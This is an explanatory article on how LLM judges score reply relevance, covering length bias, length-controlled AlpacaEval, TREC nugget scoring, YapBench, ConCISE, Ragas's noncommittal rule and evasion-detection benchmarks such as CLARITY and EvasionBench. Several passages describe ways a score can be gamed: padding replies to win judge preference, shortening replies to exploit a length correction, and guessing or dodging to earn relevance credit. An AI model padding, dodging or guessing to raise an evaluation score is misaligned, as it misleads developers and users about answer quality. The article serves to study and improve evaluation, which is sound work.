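*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measures how much more often a judge prefers the longer reply than human annotators do. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the excess ranges from −5.3 to +8.3 percentage points across twelve sets of comparisons and averages 2.8. That is small beside the same model's +0.40 in Soumik's pairs, although the two scales differ. In ordinary comparisons the replies differ in content, which probably decides most verdicts, and length has more influence when the content is nearly equal.

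A developer who compares two versions of a chatbot will often see replies that give the same answer at different lengths. A judge that is only slightly biased toward length in general could still favour the wordier reply in many of those comparisons.

Long replies can also make a judge less accurate without making it favour them. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorts the material in six datasets by length and compares four judges: Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. On three of the datasets, accuracy generally fell as the texts got longer. On another, accuracy didn't fall, and some judges did better with longer texts. The paper didn't add padding to the texts, so its results are evidence about long material in general.

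### Irrelevant and unrequested facts

Soumik and Tapwal et al. both used redundant padding and asked which text was better overall, not which was more relevant. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of how a relevance judge would treat Reply B, which adds new facts.

Irrelevant padding is probably the easiest kind for a judge to spot. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an LLM-based system for scoring written test responses and found that off-topic responses usually received large penalties, often the lowest possible score. But a response that is entirely off topic is easier to judge than a good answer followed by an irrelevant sentence, because the system has no good answer to weigh against the irrelevant material.

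On-topic but unrequested facts are a harder case, because a judge may have reason to value them. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* summarizes a 2024 analysis that split a reply's success with LLM judges into two parts, its general desirability and the amount of information it contained. In that analysis, longer replies won more often mainly because they contained more information. If that still holds, new facts about the museum should raise the score more than repeated statements about Mondays, even though neither helps the visitor decide when to come.

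## Can a metric be changed so that padding does not pay?

Evaluators have tried four remedies: correcting a judge's verdicts for length afterwards, comparing only replies of similar length, giving each reply a length allowance, and measuring the excess text separately. All four reduce how much padding can raise a score. But most of them target length, and a long reply isn't always padded.

### Subtracting the effect of length

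AlpacaEval tests chatbots on 805 typical user instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, respond to each instruction, and GPT-4 Turbo also judges the replies. The tested model's win rate is the average probability the judge assigns to that model's reply being better, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

Developers could raise this score simply by telling a model to give more detail. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what the win rate would be if both models' replies had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

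$$P(\text{win}) = \mathrm{logistic}\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. θ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, γ<sub>x</sub> is the difficulty of instruction *x*, and ψ is the weight given to that difficulty for the tested model. The middle term is the effect of length. Δ*L* is the difference in length between the two replies, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly the difference affects the verdicts. The tanh function flattens out, so the first extra paragraph matters more than the tenth.

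After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose θ is 0.2, φ is 1, the instruction term is 0 and a reply is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, so the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.2 + 0.76), or 72%. Setting the length term to zero lowers that chance to logistic(0.2), or 55%.

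The correction was tested by telling several models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates in percent, and the swing is the difference in win rate between the two instructions.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Swing | Corrected: concise | Corrected: detailed | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
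| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 6.2 |

The correction works very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the swing hardly narrows, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it widens slightly. Dubois and colleagues report that the variation across instructions fell from 25% to 10% of the average score, but part of that drop occurs because the corrected scores are higher. Some of the remaining swing may be deserved, since a model that gives more detail may answer more of the question.

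Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's public votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase had a p-value of 0.07, so it is only suggestive. On the corrected leaderboard, the older GPT-4 rose 20 places and several open models fell 8. Dubois and colleagues think the developers of some open models may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

The correction made it possible to inflate the score by shortening replies. A developer could cut most replies to a few characters and keep in full only those that were clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's replies, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps φ, the estimated effect of length, small unless the data strongly support a large value.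 This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

The regression also needs replies that vary in length. If every reply were longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the length term would be nearly constant, and the regression couldn't separate it from the model's general advantage. The penalty on φ would then shift most of the score gain from padding into θ, where the correction doesn't remove it. Because the regression doesn't use the content of a reply, it also can't distinguish a reply that is long because it is complete from one that is long because it is padded with irrelevant detail.

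Length-controlled win rates are still in use. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports them alongside raw win rates for a new training method. The same regression could in principle correct a relevance judge's average score for length, but it needs hundreds of verdicts and does not correct the score of a single reply.

### Comparing replies of similar length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, object that correcting for length after the judge has given its verdict is too late, because length has already affected that verdict. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one for each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge then compares each test reply with the reference from the same band, so length alone gives a longer reply less of an advantage.

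They also had 25 people who work with language models vote on the same comparisons. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's win rates in percent under three instructions, one of which was to make replies detailed, relevant and logical.

| Instruction | People, usual reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
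| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

With matched references, the judge and the people differed by only about one percentage point. With the usual reference, the length-controlled figure for concise replies was 24 points above the human one. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence against length control. That seems too harsh, because the people voted on replies of unequal length, while the length-controlled figure estimates the result for replies of equal length. That estimate is closer to the 29.6% that people gave when the lengths were roughly matched, though for the third instruction it is still 9.5 points too low.

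Matching also helps show how much of an improvement is real. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, tends to make replies longer. It raised one 70-billion-parameter model's average reply length from 184 to 267 words and its win rate by 8.3 points. Against matched references, the win rate rose by 7.0 points, so most of the gain remained. The smallest model in the same family kept about two thirds of its gain.

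The bands are too wide for short factual questions. Reply A has 6 words and Reply B has 21, so both would be compared with a reference of up to 200 words. Narrower bands would help, but matching lengths can only remove the advantage of padding. It doesn't favor A, because a padded reply is compared with a reference that GPT-4 Turbo may have lengthened to fit its band. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a particular length may reduce its quality or change its meaning.

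### Is more information a bias or a merit?

Length matching relies on the earlier distinction between a reply's desirability and the amount of information it contains. Hu and colleagues use desirability to cover properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and a lack of toxicity. They call the amount of information "information mass" and measure it by conditional entropy, which excludes information already in the instruction.

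The experiments varied one factor while holding the other roughly steady. Pasting a reply three times adds no information, and it lowered GPT-4's win rate below 50%. Filling replies with broad, unrelated details, at a similar information mass, lowered it substantially. When replies differed only in the level of detail requested, the detailed ones did best and the concise ones worst. The judge therefore rewarded information, up to a point, rather than length itself. Reference answers averaging 146 words won 21% of comparisons with the standard reference, those averaging 708 words won 71%, and those averaging 913 words won 67%.

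People also liked detail, giving the concise replies a win rate of only 10.8% against the usual reference, even lower than the judge did. A judge that shares this preference predicts human votes correctly, so calling the preference a bias needs further argument.

The argument against scoring relevance with conditional entropy is that it counts the wrong information. Information mass measures how much a reply contains that the question didn't, while the entropy reduction discussed earlier measures how much the reply reduces the visitor's uncertainty about Monday opening. Mentioning the sandstone front increases information mass, because nobody could have predicted it from a question about opening days, but it doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

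Whether extra information helps therefore depends on what the question calls for. Someone who asks for an explanation of photosynthesis usually gains from a fuller reply. In a case described by Hu and colleagues, a user asked only whether a tweet was offensive, and the judge preferred a very long answer while people preferred a shorter one. Matching the answers' lengths brought the judge and the people into agreement, but it did so by changing the competing answer, without anyone having to decide how much information the question called for.

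### An allowance for each fact

An older method does require that decision. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2003, *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, by Voorhees, described a pilot with questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" Human assessors listed the facts an answer might contain, called nuggets, and marked some as vital. Recall, *R*, is the share of the vital facts that a reply includes.

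Recall alone would be useless as a score, because a system could get full marks by returning every document it had. Voorhees also needed to measure precision, the share of a reply's facts that belong there, but the assessors found counting all the facts in a reply unworkable. She used length instead, which she called a crude approximation. A statement-share score has an LLM judge do the counting.

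Each listed fact in a reply earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. If the reply's length *L* is within the total allowance, its precision *P* is 1. Otherwise

$$P = 1 - \frac{L - \text{allowance}}{L} = \frac{\text{allowance}}{L}$$

It is easy to assume that only vital facts earn the allowance, but optional facts do as well, and Dang's slides on TREC scoring confirm it. An optional fact adds nothing to recall, so including it is neither rewarded nor, within its 100 characters, punished. The final score combines the two measures. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, gives recall three times the importance of precision:

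$$F = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}$$

In the Christopher Reeve example, the assessor listed six facts and marked three as vital. One system's reply contained two of the vital facts and one optional fact, for a recall of 2/3 and an allowance of 300 characters. The reply is about 170 characters long, so its precision is 1 and this formula gives 0.69. It includes the meaningless fragment "the name attraction", which does not lower its score.

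The museum replies show how much padding the allowance permits. Suppose the only listed fact is that the museum is closed on Mondays. Reply A has 23 characters without spaces and Reply B has 98. Both are within the allowance of 100, so both score the maximum of 1, and Reply B loses nothing for mentioning the date, the sandstone and the staircase. If the chatbot added more about the building until the reply reached 200 characters, precision would fall to 0.5 but the score would fall only to 0.91. At 1,000 characters the score would still be 0.53. A reply that stays within its allowance but omits half of the vital facts also scores 0.53, so this formula penalizes omitting half the answer as much as writing ten times the allowance.

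The allowance handles helpful additions better than a fixed penalty per word. If the assessor listed "open on Tuesdays" as an optional fact, a chatbot could mention it and gain another 100 characters of allowance. But someone has to think of that fact in advance, or notice it in the replies while drawing up the list.

TREC has since revived the fact lists for answers by language models. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) treats Voorhees's method as a sound basis for evaluating systems that fetch documents before they answer. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2026 rules, which limit every answer to 1,024 words and score it on its coverage of listed facts, its citations and direct comparisons with other answers.

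A fixed length limit stops a system from returning everything it has found, but the coverage score doesn't penalise excess words below that limit. Unneeded text lowers the score only if it takes up space that another listed fact could have used. Irankhah and colleagues' answers averaged 996 words, and they concede that these can read like a list of facts with weak transitions. In one batch of 25 topics, human assessors judged that the answers contained only 46% of the vital facts. The direct comparisons may favour better organised answers, so a system tuned to collect facts won't necessarily win them.

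### Measuring the excess itself

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* introduces YapBench, a benchmark that counts surplus characters and does not score answer quality. It has 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. In 126 of them the user asks for a single fact, and in 118 the user asks for one line of code. The other 60, such as "42" or "help", contain too little information to act on.

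Each prompt comes with a minimal sufficient answer, which the team shortened until any further cut would make it incorrect or unclear. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell". The team revised or dropped prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. A reply's score is the number of characters by which it exceeds the minimal answer, or 0 if it is not longer. A model's overall score is the average of its median scores in the three groups.

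Among 76 models, the overall excess ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but the correlation of 0.21 across the 57 models with known release dates is also compatible with no trend. Individual models varied greatly between groups of prompts. GPT-5 exceeded the sufficient answer by a median of 8.5 characters on factual questions, the least of any model, but by 272.5 on prompts with too little content.

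YapBench counts the characters in surplus text but doesn't check answers for correctness, because nearly any current model should get its questions right. However, surplus text can introduce errors, which the benchmark doesn't penalize. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, but then incorrectly added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger.

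A minimal answer has to be written for each prompt, so the method doesn't suit live traffic. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, avoid this by having a language model shorten the reply in three ways. It writes a summary in new words, picks out the most relevant sentences, and deletes every word it can without changing the meaning. The less the reply shrinks, the more concise it was. The printed formula defines its terms as differences in length, which would give wordier replies higher scores. The reported results make sense only if the terms are the lengths of the shortened versions, so that the score is

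$$\mathrm{ConCISE} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{L_1}{L} + \frac{L_2}{L} + \frac{L_3}{L}\right)$$

where *L* is the number of words in the reply and the others are the numbers in its three shortened versions. A reply that can't be shortened scores 1.

Ghafari and colleagues had GPT-4o add repetition and filler to answers about Wikipedia articles, and asked three people to rate how concise the results were. The metric's scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.63 with the human ratings, depending on which model shortened the answers. When choosing the more concise of two answers, the metric agreed with people 90% to 94% of the time. A model asked directly to choose agreed 39% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

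Choosing the answer with fewer words would probably have scored about 94% too, because GPT-4o was told to make the padded versions notably longer. The paper doesn't report that baseline. The test also covered only redundant padding, since GPT-4o was told not to add new facts.

Padding that adds new facts is harder to penalize, because the shortened versions are supposed to keep the original meaning, including dates and names. The word-deleting step might reduce Reply A to "Closed Mondays", 2 words out of 6, or 0.33, and Reply B to "Closed Mondays. 1911 building, sandstone front, forty-step staircase", 8 words out of 21, or 0.38. On that component, B would count as slightly more concise than A. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* points out more generally that ConCISE compares a reply with shorter versions of itself, not with what the question needed.

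### Useful context and a second number

A length penalty also penalizes text that people need. Ghafari and colleagues, who work at an Australian bank, give the examples of disclosures that financial regulations require and explanations in teaching, which can look redundant but still matter.

When YapBench asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro answered Antarctica and explained that scientists define deserts by low precipitation, not heat. YapBench counts the whole explanation as excess, but a reader who expected the Sahara might well think a bare "Antarctica" was a mistake. The YapBench team plans to add tasks where detail helps, as a check against rewarding extreme brevity.

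One option is to report relevance and economy as separate numbers, as the table does for the museum replies. Relevance is the KL divergence for a visitor who starts at even odds and believes the chatbot. Excess is the number of characters, including spaces, that a reply has beyond "No", which would be a sufficient answer.

| Reply | Relevance (bits) | Excess characters |
|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 1.00 | 26 |
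| B (closed, plus three facts) | 1.00 | 116 |
| C (staff off) | 0.53 | 25 |
| D (hours vary) | 0 | 48 |
| E (I don't know) | 0 | 11 |
| F (Lyon's rivers) | 0 | 40 |

Neither column is enough alone. The first can't separate A from B. The second ranks "I don't know" first and puts the fact about Lyon ahead of B, even though B answers the question. An empty reply would have no excess. Together, the columns show that B answers as well as A but takes 90 more characters. A developer can require that a reply answer the question, then prefer the shortest reply that does, without having to decide how many bits offset an extra word.

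This is the better way to report results, but the relevance score must not itself reward length. If the score comes from an LLM judge that favours long replies, padding still raises the first number, and the second only gives the developer a reason to check what the extra text contains.

The other limit is that the excess depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a sufficient answer. Suppose the museum opens on Mondays that are public holidays, and the chatbot says, "No, it is closed on Mondays, except on public holidays." Measured against "No", this reply has 53 excess characters, more than the evasion in D. The visitor needs the exception only if the Monday is a public holiday. A developer who wants the chatbot to mention it has to include it in the sufficient answer before the test begins.

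## Can a reply that avoids the question score as relevant?

An evasive reply can score well on any metric that rewards staying on the subject. Reply D, "Opening hours vary, so visitors should plan ahead", is on the subject but doesn't mention Mondays. Reply E, "I don't know", has no particular subject. The table compares both with Reply A, the direct answer. The decimals for the text-based metrics are illustrative, and the row for question regeneration doesn't apply Ragas's rule for noncommittal replies.

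| Measure | A (closed) | D (hours vary) | E (I don't know) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of question and reply | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Information-gain score | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Question regeneration | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Statement share | 1 | 0 to 1, depending on the judge | 1, by a special rule |
| Dong and colleagues' scale | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Roberts's rule | relevant | not relevant | not relevant |
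| KL divergence (bits) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

For D, the guessed questions might be "What are the opening hours?", "Is it open every day?" and "Do visitors need to plan ahead?" If their similarities to the real question are 0.70, 0.72 and 0.50, the average is 0.64. A bare "No" answers the question completely but scores only 0.15. "I don't know" could be a reply to almost any question, so the questions guessed from E have little in common with the real one.

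KL divergence might give D slightly more than 0. If a visitor takes varying hours as a faint hint that the museum closes on some days, and goes from 50% to 55% sure that the answer is "closed", D scores 0.007 bits, less than a hundredth of A's score.

A statement-share score depends on how strict the judge is. D makes two statements, that hours vary and that visitors should plan ahead, and a judge could reject both or accept both as helpful. Axion's *Answer Relevancy*, the documentation for one such metric, describes both policies. Strict mode counts only direct answers, while the default mode also counts closely related, helpful information. By default, the metric also gives full credit for ambiguous verdicts, labeled "idk", which apparently means the judge couldn't decide. Vague advice such as "plan ahead" would benefit from both defaults.

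### The noncommittal rule

Ragas has a patch for this problem. Each time the model guesses a question from the reply, it also marks the reply as committal or noncommittal. The documentation for a tool that reproduces Ragas's metric gives the exact rule: the score becomes 0 if every attempt marks the reply as noncommittal. Otherwise the marks have no effect. If *n*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when the *i*-th attempt marks the reply as noncommittal and 0 when it doesn't, and AR is the average similarity, the final score is

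$$\left(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} n_i\right) \times \mathrm{AR}$$

Suppose the model marks D as noncommittal 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. With the default of three attempts, all three mark D as noncommittal in 51% of runs, and D keeps its 0.64 in the other 49%. Ragas calls the number of attempts "strictness", but raising it to five makes this rule more lenient, because all five attempts mark D as noncommittal in only 33% of runs. Real attempts probably agree more often, since the same model reads the same reply each time.

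GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy* shows a prompt for this double task. The prompt defines a noncommittal answer as one that is "evasive, vague, or ambiguous" and gives two examples, "I don't know" and "I'm not sure". The definition covers the dodge (D), but both examples resemble the honest reply (E), so a model that follows the examples may catch E more reliably than D.

The model also has to decide without seeing the visitor's question, since its other task is to guess it. D would be a good answer if the visitor had asked "Are the opening hours the same all year?" A dodge that states a definite fact is even harder to catch. "The museum opens at ten on Tuesdays" is neither vague nor ambiguous, so only someone who knows the question was about Mondays can tell that the reply avoids it.

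### What should "I don't know" score?

A chatbot that doesn't have the museum's Monday hours can admit it, dodge the question or guess. With the illustrative figures, admitting it scores 0 under the noncommittal rule, and dodging averages 0.31 over many runs. Guessing "No, it is closed on Mondays" scores 0.79 whether the guess is right or wrong, because the metric doesn't measure accuracy. Training a chatbot on this score alone would therefore teach it to guess when it doesn't have the answer.

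By contrast, Sutradhar and colleagues' WinSyn rubric counts "I don't know" as trivially relevant and gives it a score of 1. This makes some sense for a metric meant to detect superfluous material, since the reply contains none. But a chatbot that said "I don't know" to every question would get a perfect relevance score.

Their combined score reduces this problem because "I don't know" gets nothing for completeness, so its total is 0.70 even with full marks for everything else. A wrong guess with no support in the documents would get about 0.25, and a correct one about 0.85. Guessing would then raise the average score only if the chatbot were right more than 75% of the time, which is a sensible incentive. However, 0.70 is a generous total for a chatbot that never answers anything.

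The score given to "I don't know" replies can change a system's average considerably. Suppose a chatbot answers 70 of 100 questions with an average relevance of 0.80 and says "I don't know" to the other 30. Its overall average is 0.56 if those replies score 0 and 0.86 if they score 1. Reporting the number of unanswered questions separately from the relevance of the answers, as Langfuse advises for refusals, avoids the problem. A developer can then see that the chatbot left 30 questions unanswered and check whether it had the information to answer them.

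Replies that admit ignorance are fairly easy to count separately because they tend to use stock phrases. Evasive replies are harder to recognise, and much of the evidence on how well software detects them is based on answers from human speakers.

### Nine ways to reply to a journalist

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that politicians give clear replies to only 39% to 46% of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70% to 89% for other people. The paper describes CLARITY, a competition to detect such evasion automatically. CLARITY was part of SemEval, a series of shared tasks in which research teams test language-processing systems on the same data.

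The data come from 287 White House interviews with George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden between 2006 and 2023. ChatGPT split questions with several parts into single questions, each paired with the relevant part of the reply. Three trained annotators, supervised by a political science expert, checked the pairs against the original interviews and labelled them.

The labels have two levels, with three classes divided into nine types. A clear reply gives the requested information explicitly. A clear non-reply openly withholds it. An ambivalent reply looks like an answer but allows more than one interpretation. The table illustrates the nine types with replies to the visitor's question about Mondays. It also gives each type's share of the training data and the share of each type that one model, Grok-4-Fast, identified correctly. Tran and Dinh (2026) tested the model on 308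 pairs in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*.

| Class | Type | Museum example | Share of data | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | A: "No, it is closed on Mondays." | 31% | 80% |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | C: "The staff have Mondays off." | 14% | 30% |
| Ambivalent | General | D: "Opening hours vary, so visitors should plan ahead." | 11% | 29% |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "It is closed on Monday mornings." | 2% | 17% |
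| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Mondays are quiet in town, but our weekend tours are superb." | 11% | 52% |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | F: "Lyon lies where the Rhône meets the Saône." | 20% | 19% |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "We don't discuss opening hours here." | 4% | 75% |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | E: "I don't know." | 3% | 88% |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Which museum do you mean?" | 3% | 100% |

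The figures for the last three types are rough, because the 308 pairs include only 23 clear non-replies.

CLARITY's classes don't rank replies by relevance. The ambivalent class contains both C, which most visitors could use, and F, which is useless to all of them. E is a clear non-reply because it is open about giving no answer. To get a relevance score from these labels, a developer would have to use the nine types and still decide what score to give each.

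The training set has 3,448 pairs and the original test set has 308, for a total of 3,756. Thomas and colleagues added 237 new pairs for the competition, bringing the total to 3,993. When *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026) removed duplicates from the original data, only 2,061 pairs remained, perhaps because several parts of one question can share the same full reply.

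Annotators agreed fairly well on the class (Fleiss' kappa 0.64) and less well on the type (0.48). They almost never confused clear replies with clear non-replies (0.97), but they agreed less on the two comparisons that involved ambivalent replies (0.65 and 0.71).

### Results of the competition

Systems in the competition received a macro-F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of the replies given a label that deserve it, with recall, the share of the replies deserving a label that get it:

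$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average F1 across the classes, each weighted equally, so a system can't score well just by choosing the most common class. On the original test set, a system that called every reply ambivalent would be right 67% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 0.27.

The winning team, TeleAI, scored 0.89 on the three classes and 0.68 on the nine types. The runner-up scores were 0.85 and 0.61, and the median score on the nine types was about 0.52. The scoring was somewhat lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched any annotator's label.

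Tran and Dinh report that the organisers later revised the baselines to 0.82 for the classes and 0.57 for the types. On those figures the winner, TeleAI, beat the baseline on both tasks. Thomas and colleagues compare TeleAI with a baseline of 0.68 on both, which would mean that no team beat the baseline on the nine types and that TeleAI's margin on the classes was larger.

TeleAI first identified the type of reply and then looked up its class. It gave a language model instructions in stages, with extra definitions and examples for types that are easy to confuse. Four of the top seven systems likewise worked from type to class. In *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Sage and Greco (2026) compared this approach with predicting the class directly and found little difference, at least for RoBERTa, a smaller model they trained on the data. The staged prompts may therefore have contributed more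 to TeleAI's result than the order of the steps.

Careful prompting seems to matter even for a capable model. Sage and Greco also gave GPT-5.2 a single prompt with no worked examples, and it scored 0.74 on the classes and 0.50 on the types, well below TeleAI. An off-the-shelf relevance judge gets a prompt more like Sage and Greco's than TeleAI's, and it isn't told to look for evasion.

### Why ambivalent replies are the hard class

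Most errors confuse ambivalent replies with clear ones. Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, trained a smaller model called DeBERTa on the data, adding artificial examples of the rarer classes. The model made 102 errors on the 308 original test pairs. Of these, 81 (79%) were between ambivalent and clear replies, including 58 where it labeled an ambivalent reply as clear. It never labeled a clear non-reply as a clear reply, either in those pairs or in the 237 new ones.

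In Syed and Pedersen's examples, the model mistakes a qualified answer for a direct one when it contains a concrete claim, as in "We have increased funding, but we need to study the impact further". It makes the opposite error with direct answers in tentative language, such as "I believe we will consider raising funds". It can also miss a refusal that is accompanied by facts, as when a speaker declines to comment on the budget but offers last year's numbers.

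Large language models make similar mistakes. In Tran and Dinh's test, Grok-4-Fast classed 42% of implicit replies as explicit, and they suggest that it often treated being on topic as enough evidence that a reply was direct. D has a high cosine similarity for the same reason, but Grok-4-Fast made this mistake even though it had both the question and the reply and wrote out its reasoning before deciding.

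Step-by-step reasoning may even contribute to the problem. Tran and Dinh found that Grok-4-Fast could infer a specific meaning from vague political language. Of the general replies it misclassified, it labeled 29% implicit. Similarly, a judge of the museum chatbot could infer from D's advice to plan ahead that the museum sometimes closes, and then credit D with an answer it doesn't contain.

Grok-4-Fast's score of 19% on dodging exaggerates the problem, because it labeled most of the dodges it missed as other ambivalent types, such as general or deflection, and so still put them in the right class. Mistaking a dodge for a deflection does little harm to a relevance score, but mistaking it for an implicit answer could earn the dodge credit.

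The class sizes add to the difficulty. Ambivalent replies make up 59% of the training data, so a model trained on it tends to choose that class when a reply is hard to classify. The system in Stefan and Nisioi's *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) labelled 36% of clear replies and 31% of clear non-replies as ambivalent, but only 17% of ambivalent replies as clear. Syed and Pedersen's model, trained with extra examples of the other two classes, mostly erred in the opposite direction. A grader's training can therefore determine whether it more often mistakes direct answers for evasions or evasions for direct answers.

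Some of these cases have no single right answer. All three annotators chose the same type for only 125 of the 308 test replies. Stefan and Nisioi's system matched the majority label on 58% of those, compared with 32% of the 150 replies where the annotators split two to one. Its confidence couldn't be used to tell which verdicts to distrust. When each model in the system classified training pairs it hadn't been trained on, the system's average confidence in the class was about 0.9 even when it was wrong.

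### Evasion on earnings calls

Company executives also have reasons to avoid questions. On earnings calls, they report results and then take questions from financial analysts. For *EvasionBench*, Ma, Lin and Yang (2026) collected 22.7 million question-and-answer pairs from transcripts of these calls and used some of them to build a test of evasion.

EvasionBench, released in January 2026, classifies replies into three levels of evasion. A direct reply explicitly and completely addresses the core of the question. An intermediate reply gives related context but sidesteps the core. A fully evasive reply ignores the question, refuses to answer it or goes off topic. Ma and colleagues first tried five levels, but agreement between annotators was too low, with a kappa below 0.5.

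Unlike CLARITY, EvasionBench puts open refusals and complete changes of subject in the same category. An executive who says "we don't provide that granularity" gets the same label as one who simply changes the subject. Like the noncommittal rule, this gives no credit for being open about not answering.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash labelled the training replies independently. When their labels differed, those two models and GPT-5.2 voted on which was more accurate. This produced 84,000 training examples. A separate set of 1,000 replies, with equal numbers at each level, has human labels. A second person labelled 100 of these and agreed with the first on 89, for a kappa of 0.835. Ten of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate level.

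Ma and colleagues then trained a small model, Eva-4B, on the examples and compared it with much larger ones. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Model | Fully evasive | Intermediate | Direct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva-4B | 92.4 | 80.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 78.3 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5 | 79.3 | 82.4 | 84.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 89.6 | 74.7 | 84.4 | 82.9 |
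| GPT-5.2 | 91.2 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 80.9 |

The top three are effectively tied, since half a percentage point is only about five replies out of 1,000. Eva-4B was also trained on labels that Claude and Gemini helped produce, so its similar performance is unsurprising. In practice, a small, cheap model can match them on this task, although it scored only 34.3 before training.

All five models did best at detecting full evasion, and the top four did worst on the intermediate level. A museum reply such as D would probably belong at that level, because it discusses opening hours but avoids the question about Mondays.

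When an analyst asks "how much" or "what percentage" and an executive lists particular actions without giving a number, Eva-4B tends to mislabel the reply as direct because it is specific. People label it intermediate because the number is missing. The museum would be giving this kind of reply if it answered "How many people visit on Sundays?" with "We have hired more guides and opened a second ticket desk." Unlike D, this reply isn't vague, so a grader looking for hedges and generalities would miss it.

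Ma and colleagues report this pattern only for Eva-4B and don't say how often it occurs. The model's most common mistake, making up 52% of its 152 errors, was the opposite one of labelling a direct reply intermediate, typically because the executive used cautious language. Asked whether something was still expected to happen, one executive said, "We do expect it to occur soon." That answers the question, but the model apparently treated "soon" as a sign of evasion. Penalising every hedge would therefore lower the scores of some good answers as well as evasive ones.

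The rating also depends on which model grades the reply. Of the 3,645 replies where the first two models disagreed, Claude labeled 53% "direct", while GPT-5.2 labeled 57% "intermediate". These replies were the most disputed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary ones. But a chatbot that often gives borderline answers could be rated much more evasive by one model than by the other.

### From politicians to chatbots

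Neither CLARITY nor EvasionBench contains replies from chatbots, so their results don't show how often a relevance judge would catch a chatbot's evasions. Ma and colleagues think their method could also work on political interviews and legal testimony, but they haven't tested this. Thomas and colleagues warn that systems built for presidential interviews may not work even for press briefings or parliamentary debates.

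Limited evidence suggests that transfer is difficult. Sage and Greco trained models on questions and answers from earnings calls before training them on the presidential interviews, but this brought no consistent improvement and made training less stable. They used a different earnings-call dataset than EvasionBench, one with seven types of evasion, so mismatched labels may have been part of the problem.

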